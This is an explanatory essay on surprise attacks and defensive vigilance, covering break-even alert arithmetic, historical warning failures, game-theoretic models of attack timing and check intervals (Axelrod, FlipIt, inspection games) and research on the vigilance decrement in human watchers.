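# The costs of sustained vigilance and the attacker's choice of timing

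## What it costs to wait for an attack

A surprise attack is one the defender has not prepared for. Armies, police forces, governments with nuclear weapons and companies that run computer networks all face this problem. The attacker chooses the date and prepares for it, while the defender, not knowing the date, must choose every day between spending resources on readiness and risking being caught unprepared. Satellites and modern intelligence have not ended surprise attacks. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* counts among recent victims Israel, which Hamas attacked in October 2023, and Iran, which Israel struck in June 2025.

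A defender's alert posture is how ready its forces or staff are to respond at a given moment. An army usually goes from a low posture to a high one by mobilizing, which means calling up reserves and moving forces from a peacetime to a wartime footing. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), a paper by an Israeli colonel, divides preparedness into basic measures, which a state maintains at all times as a minimum, and emergency measures, which it adds when a warning comes in. Chorev writes that the Israeli army cannot hold its units at full readiness for long, and that its basic preparedness normally falls far short of what a massive attack would demand. Emergency measures have to make up the difference, and they take time to carry out.

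Warning time, the interval between the first usable sign of an attack and the attack itself, therefore matters a great deal, and it varies widely. The Forge, an Australian military journal, reports that Australia's defence planners used to count on ten years of it but no longer do. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reports that American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Troop movements towards the border then made the danger clearer, and the last sign came only days before the first bombardment, when Russia set up field hospitals near the border.

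### The break-even rule

Suppose that each day is a separate decision. Let p be the chance that the attack comes today, c the cost of one day on full alert, and L the loss that readiness averts. L is smaller than the total damage, because even a ready defender suffers some. If an attack would cost 8 billion dollars against a defender standing down and 3 billion against one on alert, L is 5 billion. Leaving out the damage that happens either way, the defender's costs look like this:

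| | Attack today | No attack today |
|---|---|---|
| Full alert | c | c |
| Ordinary posture | L | 0 |

Alert costs c whatever happens. The ordinary posture costs L with probability p, so on average it costs p × L. Being on full alert today therefore pays only if

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

Weather forecasters have long used the same table to work out when a warning is worth acting on. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering a call costs the village 60 dollars, because six villagers each lose an hour of work at 10 dollars an hour. A wolf costs it 600 dollars by taking three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should call whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. He could then be wrong up to 90% of the time and the village would still benefit, but the villagers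 in the fable stopped coming after two or three false calls.

Suppose a day of full alert costs a country 10 million dollars, and being ready would avert a loss of 5 billion. The alert is worth its cost when p, the probability of an attack that day, exceeds 10 million divided by 5 billion, or 0.2%. If such an attack comes about once in ten years, the base rate, or share of days with an attack, is one in 3,650, about 0.027%. On an average day, the expected loss from standing down is about 1.4 million dollars, against 10 million for the alert. Over the decade, permanent alert would cost 36.5 billion dollars to avert a loss of 5 billion. A rational defender with these numbers stands down on ordinary days, knowing that the attack will probably come on a day that looks ordinary.

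American cities once reported costs close to the figure of 10 million a day. In 2002 the US government introduced a color-coded scale of terrorist threat, and local governments responded each time it raised the level from yellow to orange. Governing's *Orange Crush* describes how Tulsa used a forklift to place 2,000-pound concrete barriers across the way into a water treatment center, posted a guard at the City Hall garage, and then undid it all when the level dropped. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending a total of 70 million dollars a week. That estimate came from a survey of 145 cities, and American City & County's *In One Door, Out The Other* reports that it covered spending caused by the war in Iraq as well as by the alert.

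Other estimates of c vary widely. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the cost at 1 billion dollars a week at the federal level alone. The General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, reported much lower costs in *Homeland Security* (2004). The extra costs that federal agencies reported generally came to under 1% of their homeland security budgets for the year, though the auditors called the data imprecise and possibly incomplete. The figure was low partly because most of the agencies that replied ran heightened security all the time, so an orange alert added little. At 1 billion a week, with L still at 5 billion, the rule's break-even chance of attack rises from 0.2% to nearly 3% a day.

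### What a warning changes

A defender that knew only the base rate would do the same thing every day. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that a forecast user with only the long-run average either always takes precautions or never does, whichever is cheaper. With perfect warning, the country in the example would go on alert for a single day in ten years and pay 10 million dollars instead of 5 billion. Real warnings fall between these two cases. They are valuable because they raise p for a short time, so the defender can pay for readiness on a few days and save the money on the rest.

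In the example, a sign must raise p by a factor of a little over seven to justify an alert. Suppose a burst of enemy radio traffic occurs on one ordinary day in a hundred and on the eve of half of all attacks. It is then fifty times as common before an attack as at other times, and it raises the chance of attack from 0.027% to about 1.35%. The expected loss from ignoring it is about 68 million dollars, nearly seven times the cost of a day's alert, so the defender ought to respond. Over a decade, the defender will respond about 37 times, at a cost of about 370 million dollars, and will have an even chance of being on alert when the attack comes. About one alert in 74 will precede a real attack.

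The other 73 are false alarms, warnings raised when no attack is under way or coming. An attack that arrives without a warning, or with a warning that nobody acts on, is a miss. The defender's alert threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a watcher raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out the best threshold for a given kind of signal and finds that it depends only on the probability of the event and the ratio between the cost of the event and the cost of the precaution. When L is far larger than c, the best threshold is low and nearly all the alarms are false. The example country could go on alert 500 times in ten years, about one day a week, and do no worse than a country that never went on alert, provided that one of those alerts fell on the day of the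 attack.

Few people would put up with that. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, explained why with a story about two parrots, which the historian Azar Gat retells in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by the Israeli research institute INSS. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace every day. After thousands of days the blue parrot has been right every time, and Zeira asked which one you would believe. On the numbers above, the blue parrot's advice is also cheaper to follow, at 5 billion dollars a decade compared with 36.5 billion for the red parrot's. But both parrots give the same forecast whatever the enemy does, so neither gives a useful warning, and being right on 99.97% of days is no evidence that an adviser can see an attack coming.

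A warning that is vague about the date costs the defender far more than a precise one. If the sign points to an attack tomorrow, a 0.2% chance justifies the alert. If it points to an attack at some time in the next month, the defender must pay for thirty days, or 300 million dollars, and the chance has to exceed 6%. The three orange alerts that GAO studied, between March 2003 and January 2004, lasted 31, 11 and 20 days. Vagueness about place has a similar effect. Charlotte, North Carolina, did not join three of the first four national orange alerts because its homeland security director, Wynn Mabry, saw no sign of a threat to the Charlotte region. Under the break-even rule, that was reasonable, since a general warning had barely raised p for his city. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), when the government raised the level again in August 2004, it did so only for the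 financial sectors of New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington, which lowered c for everybody else.

Under the rule, a very small p is enough when L is a country's survival, so an alert can be justified even if an attack seems unlikely. On October 5, 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the Israeli chief of staff put the regular army on high alert even though his intelligence chief rated the likelihood of war as extremely low. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes this choice as risk management.

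The arithmetic is less trustworthy for attacks than for bad weather. A storm is no more likely to come on a day when everybody has gone home, but an attacker who can observe the defender's readiness will prefer that day. So p is higher than the ten-year average implies on days of low readiness, and lower on days of high readiness. Dennis Beyer, an emergency planner in Tulsa, defended the city's barriers on the ground that high readiness can deter attacks. He argued that terrorists might decide Tulsa was not worth the effort, and said, "You don't know how many you prevent." He is right, but a defender can neither measure this benefit nor rule it out.

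### Detect, judge, decide, act

So far the example has assumed that a defender who receives a warning is ready the same day. In practice, somebody has to detect the sign, judge what it means, decide what to do about it, and act. Copple, drawing on the strategist Thomas Mahnken, describes a very similar chain of steps and points out that it can break at any of them. On the morning of December 7, 1941, the failure was in judgment. US Army radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft at 7:02, about an hour before the bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, and telephoned a report. The duty officer, Kermit Tyler, mistook the aircraft for American B-17 bombers due in from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

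Each step also takes time. The warning-to-action gap is the time between receiving a warning and carrying out an effective response, and the defender needs it to be shorter than the warning time. If reserves take two days to reach the front, even an accurate alarm on the evening before the attack comes too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that returns to Pearl Harbor, examines the analyst's choice of when to warn. By waiting, the analyst learns more and is less likely to raise a false alarm, but the decision maker loses lead time.

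An attacker can target any of the four steps. The Japanese fleet made itself harder to detect by keeping radio silence on its way to Hawaii while stations in Japan sent false traffic. In 1968 the Soviet Union passed off its build-up against Czechoslovakia as an exercise, and in 1990 American satellites could see the Iraqi army massing near Kuwait, but Washington took it for pressure in a dispute over an oil field. Gat, who gives both cases, also recalls that Stalin forbade cross-border patrols in 1941 for fear of provoking Germany, so even looking harder was risky. A well-chosen date does the most harm to the last step, acting. The Arab planners of 1973 settled on early October partly because, as Chorev notes, they expected more Israeli soldiers than usual to be on leave for the Jewish holiday.

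Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argues in *Surprise Attack* that the decision is the step that fails most often, because political leaders do not believe the warnings that intelligence services give them. The invasion of Ukraine supports him in part, since Copple reports that it surprised Germany and France because they refused to believe that Putin was serious. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), wrote that people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. Leaders who wait to be sure are using a threshold close to 100%, while the break-even rule in the example calls for 0.2%.

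The four steps are still a simplification. Betts argues in an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), that analysis and decision interact rather than happening in a neat order. Chorev describes one mechanism, in which leaders who are more committed to a policy demand stronger evidence before accepting a warning that contradicts it. Leaders' preferences can therefore determine how much evidence a warning needs before any analyst has seen a sign of attack.

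### Waiting has a price for the attacker too

Gat lists thirteen wars of the twentieth century that opened with an attempt at surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that the surprise succeeded in all thirteen. He gives too little weight to the objection that an attacker who sees a ready defender can simply postpone. If attackers call off the attempt whenever the defender looks ready, nearly all the remaining attempts will succeed, and we would expect a perfect record. The record shows how much attackers gain from choosing the day, but not how often readiness put them off. INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, a reply to Gat, argues that better preparation by intelligence services can make surprise less likely.

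An attacker who waits also takes risks, because the plan may leak or become outdated. In February 2022, American intelligence publicly named a date for the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which began later than predicted.

The defender's cost, c, combines the cost of watching with the cost of being able to act on what the watchers see. People watch badly when nothing happens for years, but machines don't get bored. The hope that better technology will end surprise is old, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* argued against it in 1996. But machines that can watch everything, all the time, at little cost are new. If they take over the watching, and perhaps some of the judging, it is unclear whether defenders will still benefit from standing down on most days, or attackers from waiting for one of those days.

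## Models of when to attack and how often to check

The break-even rule takes the chance of an attack as given, but an attacker who watches the defender can change that chance. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on someone else's choices, covers this. Some of its models are for calculating when an attacker should strike, and others for calculating how often a defender should check for an attack that has already happened.

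### Saving a surprise for the right day

Most ways of surprising an enemy wear out with use. A double agent who passes on one big lie will probably never fool anyone again, and a software company will repair a flaw that an attack reveals. The attacker has to choose between using such a resource now and saving it for a more important occasion. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) illustrates this choice with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, a player who accepts the first roll wins 7 dollars, one who waits for a three or higher wins 8.25 dollars, and one who waits for a six loses 3 dollars.

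Thirty-five years later, Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. The resource in their version is a way into a particular target's computers. It often relies on a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Each year the attacker decides whether to use it. Five quantities matter:

- the stakes, s: what the attacker would gain by using the resource this year
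- Stealth, S: the chance that the resource still works next year if the attacker uses it now
- Persistence, P: the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone
- the discount, w: what a dollar received next year is worth today
- the threshold, T: the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the resource

Write Pr(s ≥ T) for the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G(T) for the average gain in the years when they do. The value of the resource, V, is then

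V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

An attacker who uses the resource collects G(T) and still has it next year with probability S. One who waits collects nothing and still has it with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Suppose that a die sets the stakes each year, at anything from one to six, and that w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. With a threshold of three, the stakes are high enough in two years out of three and average 4.5 in those years, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24, or 0.52, and V is about 5.77. No other threshold does better:

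| Lowest roll on which the attacker strikes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the resource, V | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

Striking too readily reduces this attacker's expected value only slightly, while waiting for stakes of six halves it. The best threshold depends on how much an attack reduces the chance of still having the resource next year. In this case, striking lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.9 × 5.77, or about 2.1. Striking is therefore worthwhile at stakes of three but not at one or two.

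A more watchful defender lowers both S and P, and the two changes push the attacker in opposite directions. Thorough investigation of attacks lowers S, because a resource rarely survives its first use. Each attack then uses up more, so the attacker waits for higher stakes. Prompt repair of software flaws lowers P, so that a resource left unused may be worthless next year, and the attacker strikes sooner. With the same die and the same w, the formula gives:

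| Defender | P | S | Best threshold | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.46 |
| Investigates attacks well | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| Investigates well and repairs flaws promptly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 5.47 |

Each increase in a defender's watchfulness makes the attacker's resource less valuable, but the first increases delay the attack and later ones bring it forward. A defender who investigates every attack but leaves old flaws unrepaired gives attackers a reason to save their best methods for a crisis.

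The best time to attack also depends on how unevenly the stakes are spread. In international politics, a few crises matter far more than the rest. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker in the example should wait for a four rather than a three. Criminals who live off stolen credit cards face much the same stakes every day, so they do best to attack at once and keep going. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that a defender should not judge its vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because the attacker may be saving a means of attack for when they are high. Axelrod had argued in 1979 that leaders tend to be too sure they can predict an opponent just when the stakes get large. He also thought that better technology for observing an opponent might increase the potential for surprise and deception.

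Some resources last a long time. Over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so persistence (P) would be close to 1 for an attacker who knew of one. Axelrod and Iliev contrast this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its persistence was probably low because it depended on four zero-day exploits at once, and it was built for stealth (S), so under the model it should be used quickly. They think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths to Japan in a dispute over an arrested trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, so China lost a source of pressure that could have lasted for years. Axelrod and Iliev estimated S and P after they knew how each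 case had turned out, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

### When neither side can see the other's moves

In Axelrod's model, only the attacker makes decisions. *FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, introduced a game in which the defender makes them too. Two players compete to control one thing, such as a password or a server. Either can move at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and whoever moved last is in control. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player can find out who is in control only by paying for a move. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender moves by resetting, for example by changing the password or reinstalling the server's software. The defender pays for a reset whether or not anybody has broken in. A player's benefit is the share of time spent in control minus the average cost of moves per unit of time.

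Suppose that in this game a reset costs the defender the equivalent of 3 days of control, a break-in costs the attacker the equivalent of 12, and both sides move at regular intervals, each starting on a random day. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own pace, the defender resets every 24 days and the attacker breaks in every 96.

A break-in lands at a random point in the defender's 24-day cycle, so it lasts 12 days on average, which equals its cost to the attacker. The attacker controls the server 12.5% of the time and has a net benefit of zero. The defender controls it the other 87.5% of the time and spends the equivalent of 12.5% on resets, leaving a net benefit of 0.75.

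For any pair of costs, the side whose moves cost more has a net gain of zero, and the other side nets one minus the ratio of the lower cost to the higher. If the costs in the example were swapped, the attacker would net 0.75. With equal costs, each side holds the server half the time and spends everything it gains. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to reduce the cost of resets as far as possible. They recommend virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an administrator can easily rebuild from a clean copy.

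A defender can do better still by announcing its pace. If the attacker learns that resets come slightly more often than every 24 days, every break-in will gain less than the 12 days it costs, so the attacker does best to stop. The defender then controls the server all the time and gets a benefit of almost 0.875. Even a defender whose moves cost up to 1.87 times as much as the attacker's, and who would otherwise get nothing, can benefit from announcing a pace first. FlipIt can be used to calculate the value of this kind of deterrence, which Tulsa's emergency planner claimed for his concrete barriers.

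The reset dates must stay secret, though. In a harder version of the game, the attacker learns on each break-in when the defender last moved. A password thief can similarly detect a reset by trying a stolen password until it stops working. If resets come every 24 days, this attacker can break in just after each one and hold the server nearly all the time, at a cost equal to 12 days of control per break-in. The attacker's benefit is 0.5 and the defender's is −0.125, because the defender bears the cost of resets that protect almost nothing. Regular resets drive this attacker away only if they come less than 12 days apart, because then even a perfectly timed break-in costs more than it gains.

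If the defender resets at random, with the same chance of about one in 24 every day, the attacker can't use the date of the last reset to predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is then to break in about every 40 days, and the defender's benefit is 0.39, compared with −0.125 for regular resets at the same cost.

But van Dijk and colleagues prove that against an attacker who sees nothing, regular resets beat any schedule that draws its gaps at random with the same average. A random schedule has some long gaps, and a break-in is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. If random resets average 24 days apart, a break-in lasts 24 days on average instead of 12. Against an attacker who sees the last move, the best schedule they tried was a fixed pause followed by a random wait. In their simulations, with costs in the same ratio as in the example, a pause of about 14 days and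 a further wait averaging about 7 kept the attacker out. The defender's benefit was 0.858, compared with 0.75 for the best schedule without a pause.

### Inspectors and offenders

In another family of models, a defender chooses on each occasion whether to inspect. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these models to arms control work in the 1960s and report that auditors, insurers and environmental agencies have since used them.

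Suppose a warehouse owner decides each night whether to pay a guard 20 dollars, while a thief decides whether to come. A successful theft costs the owner 200 dollars and earns the thief 100. If the guard is there, the theft fails and the thief pays a penalty worth 300.

| | Thief comes | Thief stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on duty | owner −20, thief −300 | owner −20, thief 0 |
| No guard | owner −200, thief +100 | owner 0, thief 0 |

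If the guard is always there, the thief stays away, and the owner can save money by sending the guard home. Once the guard stops coming, theft pays again. The only equilibrium is therefore for both the owner and the thief to act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. The owner is indifferent when the thief comes on 10% of nights, since the guard costs 20 dollars, which is 10% of 200. The thief is indifferent when the guard is there on 25% of nights, since a 25% chance of losing 300 dollars balances a 75% chance of gaining 100.

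When the thief reacts to the guard, thefts settle at the break-even rate, c / L. If the guard's price falls to 10 dollars, thefts fall to 5% of nights, and the guard still works one night in four. Doubling the thief's penalty to 600 leaves thefts at 10% and cuts the guard's nights to about 14%. Lowering the cost of inspection therefore reduces attacks, but a heavier penalty only reduces inspection.

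*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) used a laboratory experiment to test the surprising prediction that heavier punishment leads to less inspection, and found that it did. The claim that crime stays the same is harder to accept, because it requires offenders to foresee that inspectors will check less often. An offender who only fears the larger fine will commit fewer offences.

In a classical version of the game by Dresher, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. Suppose a defender can be on full alert for only one of the next two days, and the attacker can see whether the alert has been used. A failed attack is worth +1 to the defender, a successful one −1, and no attack 0. If the defender always chooses the same day for the alert, the attacker strikes on the other. The defender's best strategy is to go on alert on the first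 day with probability one third, and otherwise on the second. The attacker's best strategy is to strike on the first day with probability one third, and otherwise to strike on the second only if the alert has been used. With these strategies, the attack succeeds four times in nine, fails once in nine, and doesn't happen the other four times.

### How long to leave between checks

A defender who cannot prevent every intrusion has to decide how often to look for one. Let c be the cost of a check, λ the number of intrusions per day, and v the loss for each day that an intruder goes undetected. In this calculation T stands for the number of days between checks. Checking costs c / T a day. If intrusions start at random times and each check finds whatever is there, an intruder's dwell time, the time spent inside before detection, averages T / 2, and the expected loss is λvT / 2 a day. The total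 daily cost is

c / T + λvT / 2.

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where a small change in T shifts the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which means c / T² = λv / 2, and so

T = √(2c / (λv)).

Suppose a check costs 1,000 dollars, an intrusion occurs about once in 100 days, and an undetected intruder does 2,000 dollars of damage a day. Then λv is 20, and the best interval between checks is √(2 × 1,000 / 20), or 10 days. At that interval, checks and undetected intrusions each cost an average of 100 dollars a day.

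FlipIt gives the same formula if the defender treats the attacker's pace as fixed. Control of the resource is worth 1 per unit of time in FlipIt, so v is 1. With a reset cost of 0.1 and one attack every 3.2 months, the interval is 0.8 months, or 24 days, as in the earlier example.

The total cost falls only with the square root of the cost of a check. If the cost of a check falls from 1,000 dollars to 10, the best interval between checks falls from ten days to one, and the total cost falls from 200 dollars a day to 20. If an AI system made checks that cheap, somebody would still have to deal with whatever ten times as many checks turned up.

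The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily. A thief who copies a customer database in the first hour has done the harm before the next daily check, and a missile strike does nearly all of its damage at once. Checking helps against such attacks only if it catches the attacker while the attack is in progress.

Patrolling games deal with that problem when there are several places to guard. In a simple example, a guard visits ten buildings in a fixed order, spending one period in each, and an intruder needs four uninterrupted periods to open a safe. If the intruder chooses a building and a time blindly, the guard catches him 40% of the time. If he waits until the guard has just left a building, the guard never catches him. A guard who picks a building at random each period, ignoring walking time, catches either intruder about 34% of the time. As in FlipIt, a regular schedule works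 slightly better than a random one against an attacker who can't observe it, but fails against one who can.

### How people play FlipIt

Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, tested whether people work out the best timing on their own. They paid 310 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to play against a computer program. Each person played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds. The program moved at regular intervals of one to five seconds, and a move cost as much as one second of control was worth. The players were therefore like an attacker facing a defender with a fixed schedule, and their best reply was to move immediately after the program did.

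A player who managed that would have earned close to 30 cents a round, and a draw paid 10. The average was 11 cents and the highest was 28. Players improved over the rounds, and those who knew both the program's interval and the time of its first move improved most. Players earned less in a second experiment, where the screen showed only the result of the latest move and they had to remember the rest.

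A twenty-second game tests reflexes as much as judgment, whereas a ransomware gang can study a company for weeks. Nochenson and Grossklags expected that people in longer games would almost always settle on moving just after the program. The experiment therefore suggests at most that an attacker needs some time to learn a regular schedule, and it does not show that such a schedule is safe.

### Where the assumptions fail

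Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker knows today's stakes and how often higher ones will arise. Axelrod's original model treats the stakes as independent of the decision to attack, but a government planning a war raises the stakes itself. The model also keeps S and P constant, whereas defenders usually become more watchful in a crisis, when the stakes are highest. An attacker who expected that might do better to strike before the crisis, at lower stakes than the formula recommends.

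In FlipIt each side needs to know what the other's moves cost. Suppose the defender in the example resets every 24 days, believing that a break-in costs the attacker 12 days of control, when it really costs 6. Even an attacker who never sees a reset should then break in about every 17 days. The attacker will control the server about 65% of the time, and the defender's benefit will fall from 0.75 to 0.23. A new hacking tool that halved the cost of a break-in would do the same damage to a defender whose estimate had been correct, until the defender noticed and changed its pace.

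A player might learn the other's habits instead of assuming them. *QFlip* (2019) describes a player that learns when to move by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Attackers can learn this way too, which strengthens the case for random intervals. Learning is harder when the resource is a network of many machines that change hands. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (2025) offers a fast method for estimating who controls each machine, and reports that its estimates are close to the best possible.

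Resets are rarely perfect either. FlipIt assumes that a reset removes the attacker completely, but a real intruder may have left a second way in. *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, by Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, lists later versions of the game in which resets leave the attacker with part of the resource, attacks take time to succeed, or players have limited budgets. The checking formula similarly assumes that a check always finds an intruder who is present. If each check in the earlier example finds an intruder only half the time, the average dwell time is one and a half intervals instead of half of one. The defender should then check about every 6 days instead of every 10, and the total cost rises from 200 dollars a day to about 346. These figures assume that each check has the same chance of success even after earlier checks have missed the intruder. If the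 intruder is hiding somewhere the check never looks, extra checks don't help.

Merlevede and colleagues cite an average of about 200 days for organizations to detect a successful attack. Perfect checks at regular intervals would produce that average if they were 400 days apart. For a company that expects an intrusion every 100 days, the formula would justify that interval only if a check cost as much as 800 days of an intruder's damage. More likely, companies check often but miss intrusions, or they check too rarely.

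They also add a discount on the future to FlipIt, which makes early control worth more than late control. This favors the defender, who starts in control. They find that with discounting, regular intervals are no longer always the best choice. Newer versions change the players. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders but still starts from the game with regular moves, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. *Flip Co-op* (2025) replaces the contest with cooperation, in which a person and an autonomous machine decide when one should take over from the other.

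Few of these results have been tested against real data. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) reported finding no earlier research that connected games of this kind to the timing of actual security incidents. Its model includes how long protection holds, how long detection takes and how long reaction takes. This comes closer to representing the gap between warning and action than FlipIt does, because a reset in FlipIt takes effect immediately.

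The models also assume that the defender's checks do not get worse over time. A guard in a patrolling game is as alert in the thousandth building as in the first, and a FlipIt defender does not start skipping resets after fifty unnecessary ones.

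## Why people get worse at watching for rare events

Real guards become less alert, often within half an hour. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that German submarines produced. They were well trained and had good reason to want to find submarines, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, describes his work as the first systematic attempt to study vigilance, the ability to stay alert to signals for a long time, in the laboratory.

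Mackworth built a device he called the Clock Test. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face one step every second and occasionally took a double step. Participants had to report the double steps, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

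Detection fell by about 10 percentage points after the first half hour of the two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. A watcher whose detection rate falls from 85% to 75% misses two-thirds more signals.

The people who took a break returned to their starting level. Waiting for a phone call while they watched made other participants worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when a caller urged them to try harder after an hour. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone. That warning had no effect.

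In later experiments, most of the decline came even earlier. It usually finishes within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the decline was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light. It was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes.

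### Two ways to miss more signals

Until the early 1960s, psychologists judged a watcher by the share of signals detected. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that this measure mixed up two different things. He explained by drawing two overlapping bell curves on the blackboard, which *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces.

The drawing comes from signal detection theory, in which a watcher judges each event from uncertain evidence. One curve shows how strong the evidence tends to look when there is no signal, and the other shows how strong it tends to look when there is one. Because the curves overlap, an ordinary event sometimes looks suspicious and a real signal sometimes looks ordinary. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a certain point, called the criterion. A hit is a real signal that the watcher reports.

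Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well a watcher tells signal from noise. The criterion, k, is the watcher's cut-off point, measured from halfway between the peaks. A positive k means that the watcher is reluctant to say "signal". If H is the share of signals that the watcher reports and F is the share of ordinary events that the watcher wrongly reports, then

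d′ = z(H) − z(F)

k = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. A watcher who reports 84% of signals and 16% of ordinary events therefore has a d′ of 2 and a k of 0. An hour later, the same watcher reports only 69% of signals. Three different changes could produce that fall:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | k |
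|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Looking away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the watcher sees as well as before but needs more evidence before reporting a signal. In the third, the watcher finds it harder to tell signals from ordinary events. In the last, the watcher's mind or eyes are elsewhere for part of the hour but nothing else has changed, and the formulas wrongly show this as a mixture of the previous two. The difference matters to an employer because a new instruction might correct a strict criterion but won't help a watcher who can no longer tell signals from ordinary events.

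Only the false alarms can separate a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity, and in most vigilance experiments people make hardly any. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that the two then look the same. A watcher with a sensitivity (d′) of 4 and a criterion (k) of 1, who looks at 200 ordinary events an hour, catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm about once in four hours. If k rises to 1.5, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to about one in 21 hours. An experimenter comparing two one-hour sessions will probably see no false alarms in either. Since z(0) is infinite, experimenters commonly count half a false alarm instead of none. The measured d′ then falls from 3.8 to 3.3, although the watcher's sensitivity hasn't changed.

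### What gets worse during a watch

The dispute over the two measures began in 1963 and has not ended. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that year that watchers became stricter and lost no sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor concluded that sensitivity did fall, based on a test in which a clock hand occasionally paused. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments in the 1970s. He found that the criterion consistently became stricter, while d′ fell only in some experiments, by about 20% when the fall was statistically significant.

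Raja Parasuraman then studied which tasks reduce sensitivity. In one experiment, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the standard one. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only for the people who had to rely on memory at the faster pace.

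In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The average fall was about seven-tenths as large as the ordinary random variation in the scores (an effect size of 0.71). They concluded that a real loss of sensitivity was much more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

Thomson and colleagues objected that much of this loss could be an artifact of the false-alarm problem. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures from a stream of words. One group also saw look-alikes, words for creatures without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets and appeared as often. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted every word, but when they counted only the targets and the look-alikes, where false alarms were common enough to measure, sensitivity held steady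 and the criterion became stricter. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the method and the theory, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

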